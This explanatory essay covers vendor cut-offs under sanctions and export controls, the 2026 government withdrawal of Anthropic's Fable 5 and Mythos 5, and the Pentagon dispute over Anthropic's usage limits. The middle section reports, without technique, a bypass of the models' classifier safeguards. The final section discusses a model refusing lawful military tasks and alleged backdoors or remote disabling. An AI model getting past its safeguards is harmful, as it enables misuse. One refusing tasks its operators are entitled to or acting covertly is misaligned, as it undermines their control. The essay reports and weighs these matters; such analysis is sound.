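Some licences give companies time to withdraw. After the United States imposed sanctions on four judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 5 June 2025, an OFAC licence gave companies until 8 July to wind down their dealings with them. Any money owed to a judge had to go into a frozen account in the United States, so a vendor could not refund a judge directly.

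Other licences allow particular services to continue. OFAC's *Issuance of International Criminal Court-related General Licenses* lists permissions for legal services and emergency medical care. OFAC's *General License No. 6* covers medicine, medical devices and software updates for those devices. Sanctions can evidently treat some software differently from other software, since a company could update a listed judge's insulin pump even if it could not sell the judge a word processor.

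### Why vendors cut off more than they must

*Overcompliance* means refusing dealings that sanctions allow. It is often the sensible choice for a vendor, because turning away a lawful customer usually costs only that customer's fees, and the penalties for a violation can be much larger. Breaking the ICC sanctions can bring 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026). Smaller breaches are expensive too. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) records that in October 2026 a freight company agreed to pay $175,015 over apparent violations that included helping to import a machine from a listed supplier. OFAC considered the conduct non-egregious. A settlement of that size would equal a year's revenue from about 290 designers who each pay $50 a month for software.

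Vague rules encourage caution. Zoé Paris, of a coalition of groups that support the ICC, told Justice Info that her colleagues ask themselves every day what "material support" and "providing services" mean. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer who studies the court's use of technology, thinks the sanctions are partly designed to spread this uncertainty. If so, a government can cause a wide cut-off of services without having to write it into law or defend it.

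Companies may even react to a sanction that never takes effect. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes how the US Treasury proposed in February 2026 to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in trouble in Switzerland, but the threat of losing access to dollars seems to have led it to drop the appeal.

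### Adobe's notice to Venezuela

In October 2019, Adobe told its users in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts on the 28th, citing Executive Order 13884, which President Trump had signed in August. The order banned dealings with Venezuela's government and froze its property, but did not ban dealings with Venezuelans in general. Adobe's planned cut-off still included users with no connection to the state, such as freelance designers.

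Users had about three weeks to download their files. Adobe first told them that the order prohibited refunds as well, then promised refunds to those who had bought directly from the company. On 28 October, it announced that the US government had granted it a licence and that service would continue.

Adobe may have had trouble identifying government users, since people who buy software online give a card number and an email address, not their employer's name. That would explain some caution, but it hardly explains why Adobe announced a cut-off for a whole country before obtaining a licence that it was able to get within weeks. The licence does not prove that Adobe needed one to serve private customers, because a cautious company may ask for permission to do something that is already legal.

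### Nayara Energy and European law in India

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025, the European Union listed Nayara in a package of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Employees lost their email, collaboration tools and data in Microsoft's cloud without warning or a transition plan, according to the Outlook Business article *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions*.

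The EU had some authority over Microsoft, the Indian refinery's software supplier, though none over the refinery itself. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and any business done there, even in part. Microsoft has subsidiaries and data centres in Europe, so it could not safely ignore an EU sanctions listing even when the customer was in Gujarat. A country that considers only the US government's power over American vendors therefore overlooks other governments that can put pressure on them.

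Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, arguing that the suspension breached its contract. It complained that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data and to products it held under "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). WorldECR (2025) reported that the court issued notice on 28 July and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. The court then closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

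No judge decided whether EU law required the cut-off or whether Indian contract law forbade it. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. The quick reversal gives this complaint some support, because Nayara was still on the EU's sanctions list when Microsoft restored its email. But Microsoft said it was discussing continued service with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). Microsoft may have found a lawful way to serve Nayara that it had not been sure of a week earlier.

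The practical damage is also uncertain. Nayara reduced its refining at the time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. After its services were restored, Nayara reported "no disruption to business continuity", according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with its urgent lawsuit over critical systems, though a company has reasons to stress the harm in court and reassure its customers.

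### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report published on 15 May, cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. His bank accounts in Britain were also blocked, although American sanctions do not generally bind British banks.

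Microsoft's account of these events has changed. Microsoft (2025) first told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It added that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. Both statements could be true, since Microsoft could have cut off the official while still serving the court. In July, the British government declined to comment on the reports because it understood that Microsoft had "strongly denied" them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

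In February 2026, British MPs asked Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, how safe their government's systems were. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him as saying that the decision to cut Khan off was the ICC's, "not Microsoft's". Martin Wrigley, an MP, objected that Khan had no reason to give up his account and that Microsoft had been obliged to act on the sanction. Milward replied by comparing the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides which members have email.

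Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Chavez writes that the company said the testimony was inaccurate and corrected it after reports that it had warned the court to remove Khan or lose all service. In August 2026, the committee's published transcript still contained Milward's original answer.

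Nobody seriously disputes that Khan lost a Microsoft service because of the sanction, or that the court as a whole kept its Microsoft services. It remains unclear who carried out the disconnection and exactly what Microsoft threatened. When Microsoft first confirmed that it had disconnected an official, it did not say whether this involved only a private account, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*.

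If the reports of a warning are right, the court was choosing between losing one employee's email and losing everyone's, so it matters little whose administrator closed the account. Microsoft might reply that it could not lawfully keep supplying a system through which the court provided email to a listed person. Even so, the threat would have extended a sanction on one man to an institution that the United States had not yet listed. Microsoft also changed its account of events, which affects how much customers can rely on a vendor's assurances, since the British government had treated an earlier denial as a reason not to comment.

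### The court changes its software

The ICC depended heavily on American technology. Herman von Hebel, who became its registrar in 2013, told Justice Info that the nationality of suppliers was not a topic at the time. The prosecutor's office has since built an evidence system with help from Microsoft. It stores and analyses evidence with products from two other American companies, and uses machine learning to sort material that witnesses and governments submit online. Less than three weeks after Khan's listing, Thorne (2025) examined what sanctions could mean for these AI tools in *Artificial Sanctions*.

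Court staff began backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving the court. On 31 October 2025, the court confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. Reports conflict over which side ended the relationship. In September 2026, Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software to prepare for further sanctions. A day earlier, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) had reported that Microsoft ended the relationship. The court's published plan to switch makes the Nieuws.nl account more plausible, but both could be partly true.

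On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. It had previously sanctioned 17 people under the same order, according to Mr. Sanctions' specialist blog post *October 9, 2026* (2026). Thorne had predicted that sanctions on the institution would "bring things to a halt". But on the day it was sanctioned, OFAC issued a licence for certain dealings with the court involving telecommunications and business software. The licence has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a summary of a Dutch newspaper report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

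The court has kept working under sanctions. EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026) reported in late November that the sanctions were hurting the court financially and digitally, and that its tasks sometimes felt impossible, but that the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte would begin that Monday. Investico's *Organisaties die opkomen voor mensenrechten stoppen met leveren bewijsmateriaal* reports that at least twenty human rights organisations have stopped or drastically reduced their work with the court since 2025 because of the sanctions. They supplied evidence and specialist help that software cannot replace. Some may have done more than the sanctions required, while others may have faced a real risk of prosecution.

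### Enforcement and collective harm

| | Adobe, 2019 | Khan, 2025 | Nayara, 2025 | ICC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the sanction targeted | Venezuela's government | One official | One company | The whole court |
| Who lost service, or was about to | All users in Venezuela | The official | The company | Nobody, for software under the licence |
| Legal basis | US executive order | US executive order | EU listing | US executive order |
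| Notice | About three weeks | Talks from February; the date of the cut-off is unclear | None, according to Nayara | A year of reported threats |
| Duration | Reversed on the deadline | No restoration reported | Less than two weeks | Does not apply |
| What helped the customer | A US licence | Another email provider | A lawsuit, and perhaps talks with the EU | A US licence and new software |

A vendor cannot reasonably obey only the sanctions it agrees with, since it would then be running its own foreign policy. Much of the responsibility for a cut-off therefore belongs to the government that chose the target. The vendor still has some control over how many people it cuts off, how much warning it gives them and whether they get their data back.

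Adobe's planned cut-off would have affected the most people, though Adobe gave comparatively good warning. It would have harmed people because they lived under a government that Washington opposed, and a designer's loss of Photoshop seems unlikely to have put pressure on that government. Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara was much better targeted, because the EU had sanctioned the company itself. But Microsoft apparently gave no warning, and if the loss of email had stopped fuel deliveries, Indian drivers would have suffered for a war they had no part in.

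Khan's case is the hardest to judge. The cut-off was narrow and affected the work to which the United States objected. People who think a state may punish a prosecutor for seeking a warrant could call it precise enforcement, but its precision would not justify it to those who think courts need protection from such pressure. Even if a state may punish a prosecutor in this way, the sanctions on the court as a whole are much harder to justify, because the same staff and systems serve victims in cases such as Duterte's that have nothing to do with the warrant for Netanyahu.

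Governments can reasonably argue for wide cut-offs because a listed ministry could have its employees open private accounts, and every exemption gives it another way to keep access. Vendors could reduce this problem by closing accounts that show signs of official use, though they would miss some. A ministry could do little harm with a missed Photoshop account, but it might do a great deal with an AI model that can find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems. The case for a wide cut-off is therefore stronger for a powerful model than for most software, provided that the target would use the model for harm.

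The risk of sanctions evasion rarely justifies withholding a customer's own records. Nayara's old emails would have been little more useful for evading sanctions than paper files. If the government licensed it, a vendor could close an account to new work but let the customer download its data for a month. A government could also license a hospital's continued use of a model for patients, much as OFAC allowed software updates for medical devices.

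Remedies were unreliable in all four cases. Adobe's customers depended on the company to seek a licence. Nayara got its service back, but without a ruling that could help other customers, and a smaller company might not have been able to go to court within days. The ICC depends on permission from the government that is trying to change the court's behaviour. That permission has no end date, but Chavez notes that under existing rules a licence can be revoked "in whole or in part, without notice".

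### Sanctions and AI models

The ICC's case is probably the closest that sanctions have come to reaching an AI system in 2026. The court's evidence tools are business software in the ordinary sense, and the October licence may well cover them. If the United States withdrew the licence, an American vendor would have to stop hosting those tools for the court and could no longer update any model installed on the court's own machines. OpenDesk is safer from such a cut-off because its code is open and its developer is German, though the court still needs computers to run it.

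Sanctions would be harder to apply to a hosted model than to email. An email provider can find Khan's account by name, but a model vendor would have to rely on other companies to screen the people who use the model through their applications. Both the vendor and the company that built each application would then face the incentives that led Adobe to cut off a country.

Vendors have also excluded customers when no sanctions listing required it, as Anthropic did with firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, using export controls on the models themselves rather than sanctions against a particular customer.

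## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

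On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreigners, and that night Anthropic switched them off for everybody.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Commerce sent its order | No customers, from that night | No customers, from that night |
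| 26 June | Commerce approved a list of American organisations for Mythos 5 | No customers | The approved organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | No customers until the next day | The approved organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | The public | The approved organisations, with others to follow |

### From a warning to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, as Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,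 and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said it received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. Commerce's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users worldwide had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

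Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Herrera and Nolan described the models as still offline on the evening of 18 June, though some websites later wrongly gave that date for their return. Also on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, complained of Fable 5's "continued unavailability" in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

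### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence before the company supplied either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located".

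The second phrase brought in *deemed exports*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The release counts as an export to that person's home country, so an engineer in Texas who shows controlled designs to a German colleague has, under the rule, exported them to Germany. The rule does not cover permanent residents, naturalised citizens or certain protected people such as refugees, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

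The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that banning their access could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to determine where each user was and whether that person was a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person. An IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their legal status, so a French student in Ohio looks much like any other user there. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to develop one.

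As with sanctions, Anthropic would have had to rely on other companies to check the people who used the models through their software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that requests could come from internal tools and autonomous agents as well as from people who log in. A hospital with foreign nurses could check its own staff and certify the result, but probably not in one evening.

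Even a good check would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If 50 million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5 and the check had wrongly admitted 1% of them, there would have been 500,000 possible violations, and the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. Adobe faced a similar incentive when it announced a cut-off for all of Venezuela, but it had weeks to find a narrower solution, while Anthropic had hours.

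Commerce later avoided the problem by relaxing the nationality test. Its letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5, explicitly including their foreign employees, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Identifying an organisation is much easier than identifying the nationality of everyone who works there.

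### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was uncertain because a user of a hosted model never receives the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things that the government might try to control:

- **The weights.** These are clearly technology, but they stay on the vendor's servers. A control on them would affect foreign employees who work with the weights, but not ordinary users.
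- **Dangerous answers.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A summary of a patient's records would not.
- **Any use of the model.** This is the hardest to justify, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law fell short.

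The order covered all use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the rule on deemed exports, which requires a "release" of technology. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who chats with Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or code.

Commerce could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

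The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for excluding Canadian civilians. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later. The legal doubts had made little difference to customers, because Anthropic had to comply with the order before it could contest it.

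### How dangerous the bypass was

The government feared that if Amazon's researchers could get past the safeguards within days of release, hostile hackers could too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order as a last resort after Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

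Officials may also have been concerned about Chinese access. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the export controls. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence supported such suspicions.

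Anthropic said the bypass was narrow. Its first statement described a handful of minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. After two more weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which was more serious than its first account had suggested. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

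Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it has some support from other experts. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had helped with an international agreement on export controls. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Dozens of other specialists signed an open letter making a similar case, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris and the signatories may not have known what American intelligence agencies knew.

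Part of the disagreement is about what a bypass proves. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. A bypass may therefore give access only to routine work that did not need to be blocked. Anthropic said this was true of what Amazon found, and that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

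The government's worry was still reasonable up to a point. A bypass within three days is some evidence that the safeguards are easier to beat than Anthropic hoped, even if the first bypass reveals little. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would probably find a universal bypass eventually. But this reasoning applies to every capable model with imperfect filters, as Anthropic objected, so it doesn't by itself explain why these two had to be withdrawn that night.

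In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members pressed him about who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, S&P Global reports. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although the centre could have thought that the safeguards were strong but the remaining risk was still too high.

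Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those conditions.

### The suspicion of a political motive

Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some export controls on AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether security was the real reason for the order. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, which gave critics more grounds for suspicion.

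Some officials also sounded personally aggrieved. One told Axios that colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and that "they screwed us". Axios also reported that the administration disliked Anthropic's choice of a security expert whom it considered a "radical Democrat". These remarks came after the order, so they are better evidence of bad relations than of why Commerce acted. A White House official and Sacks both said the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the order.

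Selective treatment would be stronger evidence that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The order named only Anthropic's models, although the signatories of the open letter thought that rival models had similar abilities. An official told Axios that the other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later in June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. This makes it less likely that the administration cared only about punishing Anthropic, though OpenAI received its request before a full public release, while Anthropic lost a product already on sale.

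The National Security Agency had also been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan describe. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly cut the company off when asked, according to a source close to Anthropic.

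A real security concern therefore seems to have existed before Amazon's warning. Officials could easily also have held a grudge that made them less patient. The letter gave no specific reasons and, as Kessler confirmed, there had been no review by other departments, so Anthropic's customers had no good way to tell how much each motive mattered.

### The conditions of return

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards, because the Commerce Department could choose who used it. The first group of users included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

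Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts legitimate users' harmless programming work more often.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter that Reuters saw and Sobhan summarises, he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised to let officials test major new models and their safeguards before release.

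Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a review process for new models that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. A company could still refuse to take part, but it would know how quickly Anthropic had lost two products.

### A recall and a compelled cut-off

The withdrawal was a recall, because Anthropic disabled deployed models over an alleged fault. Anthropic itself used the word when it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The withdrawal was also a compelled cut-off, because Anthropic thought the fault was minor and would have kept the models running without the order.

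The order's legal form fits a cut-off better than a safety recall. A faulty safeguard is just as dangerous when an American criminal exploits it as when a foreign one does, yet the letter left Americans at home free to use both models. If the only aim had been to keep the models from hostile states, a ban that covered British and Japanese users would have been far too broad.

The events around the letter look more like a recall, since officials had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model for everyone, and Fable 5 returned after a repair. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that companies now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. On this reading, officials wanted a general power to stop an unsafe product and used export law because it was the quickest tool.

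A French company can accept that a vendor will sometimes withdraw a faulty model from everyone, but an order that bars the company for being French gives it another reason to worry. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate kill switch against them. Americans lost access on the same night, which supports him. But they lost it only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users, and when Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return, it approved American organisations first.

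### Narrower measures

Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running and sent all software security work to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. A hospital could then have kept using Fable 5 to summarise records. But a bypass can disguise a security request as ordinary programming, so officials might not have trusted a filter that had just failed. Sending all programming to Opus 4.8 would have addressed most of this objection while keeping Fable 5 available for other work.

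Another option was for Anthropic to close access for individuals but keep it for approved organisations that it could identify and hold responsible for their staff. Commerce adopted roughly this approach for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Commerce could also have exempted Anthropic's employees and allied governments' AI safety institutes from the start, since they were among those best placed to investigate the fault.

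Blocking particular countries would have been quicker but less effective, because Anthropic already barred users in China and a capable hacker can disguise a location. Each of these measures would have been imperfect, but would have cut off fewer people who had no connection to the danger. A source told Axios that officials had hastily used a blunt instrument instead of a scalpel, partly because the technology was moving faster than the government.

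### Losses and benefits

Anthropic's figure of "hundreds of millions of people" presumably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5. Most of them probably lost little, because the model was three days old and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. According to Nolan, Al Carns, a British MP, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Even if they had, few hospitals could have tested a new model and come to depend on it in three days. Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model were at more risk, because their systems might have called a model that was no longer available.

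The organisations that defend computer systems had more to lose. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. The order also shut out cyber defenders in allied countries and restricted safety institutes outside the United States, which weakened the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

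There is little public evidence that the withdrawal prevented harm. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no report of a bypass leading to a harmful result. If its later tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same things with a model that the order did not cover. The benefit of a recall depends on how much extra harm the withdrawn model makes possible, and this bypass seems to have made almost none possible.

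A defender of the order could answer that officials had to act before those tests were complete, and that a worse bypass might exist. This is a fair argument for a short pause but a less persuasive one for an 18-day shutdown. Fable 5 returned with the same underlying model and one improved classifier, so the shutdown mainly postponed the risk from undiscovered bypasses.

The pressure from Washington may have done more good than the outage. The pressure probably made Anthropic repair the fault sooner, and it led to closer testing of later models. Officials could have demanded the repair and the testing while Fable 5 stayed available for ordinary work.

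The shutdown brought these gains but also stopped repair work. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that it did not improve safety at all. That may be too strong, since nobody outside government knows whether a hostile group was using the models. But Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did, and attackers could still use other tools to find and exploit any flaw left unrepaired during those weeks.

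## Vendor restrictions on military users

Three months before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Pentagon accused the company of having too much power over its own models. The vendor and customer were both American, so the dispute did not involve foreign law or loyalties. The Pentagon feared an *operational veto*, its term for a vendor's power to block a lawful military use of a product.

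### The two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

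In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous fighting and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails. He said Claude could not yet fight autonomously reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. In surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and he thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

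The argument about weapons resembles an ordinary product warning, which a supplier is well placed to give. The Pentagon's complaint applies more strongly to the argument about outdated law, because a company that substitutes its own rule for a law it finds inadequate is making policy.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the "all lawful uses" term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to get Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is too risky to use, while invoking the Act implies that the government can't do without it.

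Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws, and the Pentagon soon gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic two days earlier, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

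### What the Pentagon alleged

Michael's four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". It also warned that the model might contain hidden backdoors and could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

This account would fit a hosted model, but the military's copies of Claude are static deployments. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it cannot see, change or stop them. By the summer the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

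Michael also alleged that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in military operations, and he could cite a specific meeting to support this claim. He said that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two restrictions. Anthropic was offering to relax a rule, and the court found no evidence that it had sought any other role. Still, an officer who has to call a supplier before using a weapon is subject to a kind of veto, though it binds only an officer who respects the contract, because the model would go on working without the call.

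The last allegation concerned an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, which supplies software to the military, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did anything to interrupt the operation.

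Anthropic argued in its appeal brief that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without complaint and then secretly undermined its systems. This is a good response to the charge of sabotage, but it does not address the narrower worry that Anthropic might openly train its next model to refuse more requests.

### The influence that remains after delivery

A vendor with no access to a deployed model can still affect a military customer in four ways.

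| Source of influence | What the vendor can do | When the military feels it | What the military can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Make a new model refuse certain requests | When it installs that model | Test the model and reject it |
| Later versions | Withhold them or attach new terms | Over months, as the old model falls behind | Change supplier |
| Support | Stop answering questions and correcting faults | When something goes wrong | Rely on contractors and its own staff |
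| Contract | Object to a use, sue or end the agreement | After the vendor learns of the use | Negotiate, or break the term and risk a lawsuit |

Only training can affect what a model does in the middle of an operation. A model trained to refuse a certain kind of task may do so at a bad moment without anyone at the company intervening. The government relied on this in the California case once the kill switch was no longer at issue, arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral judgments.

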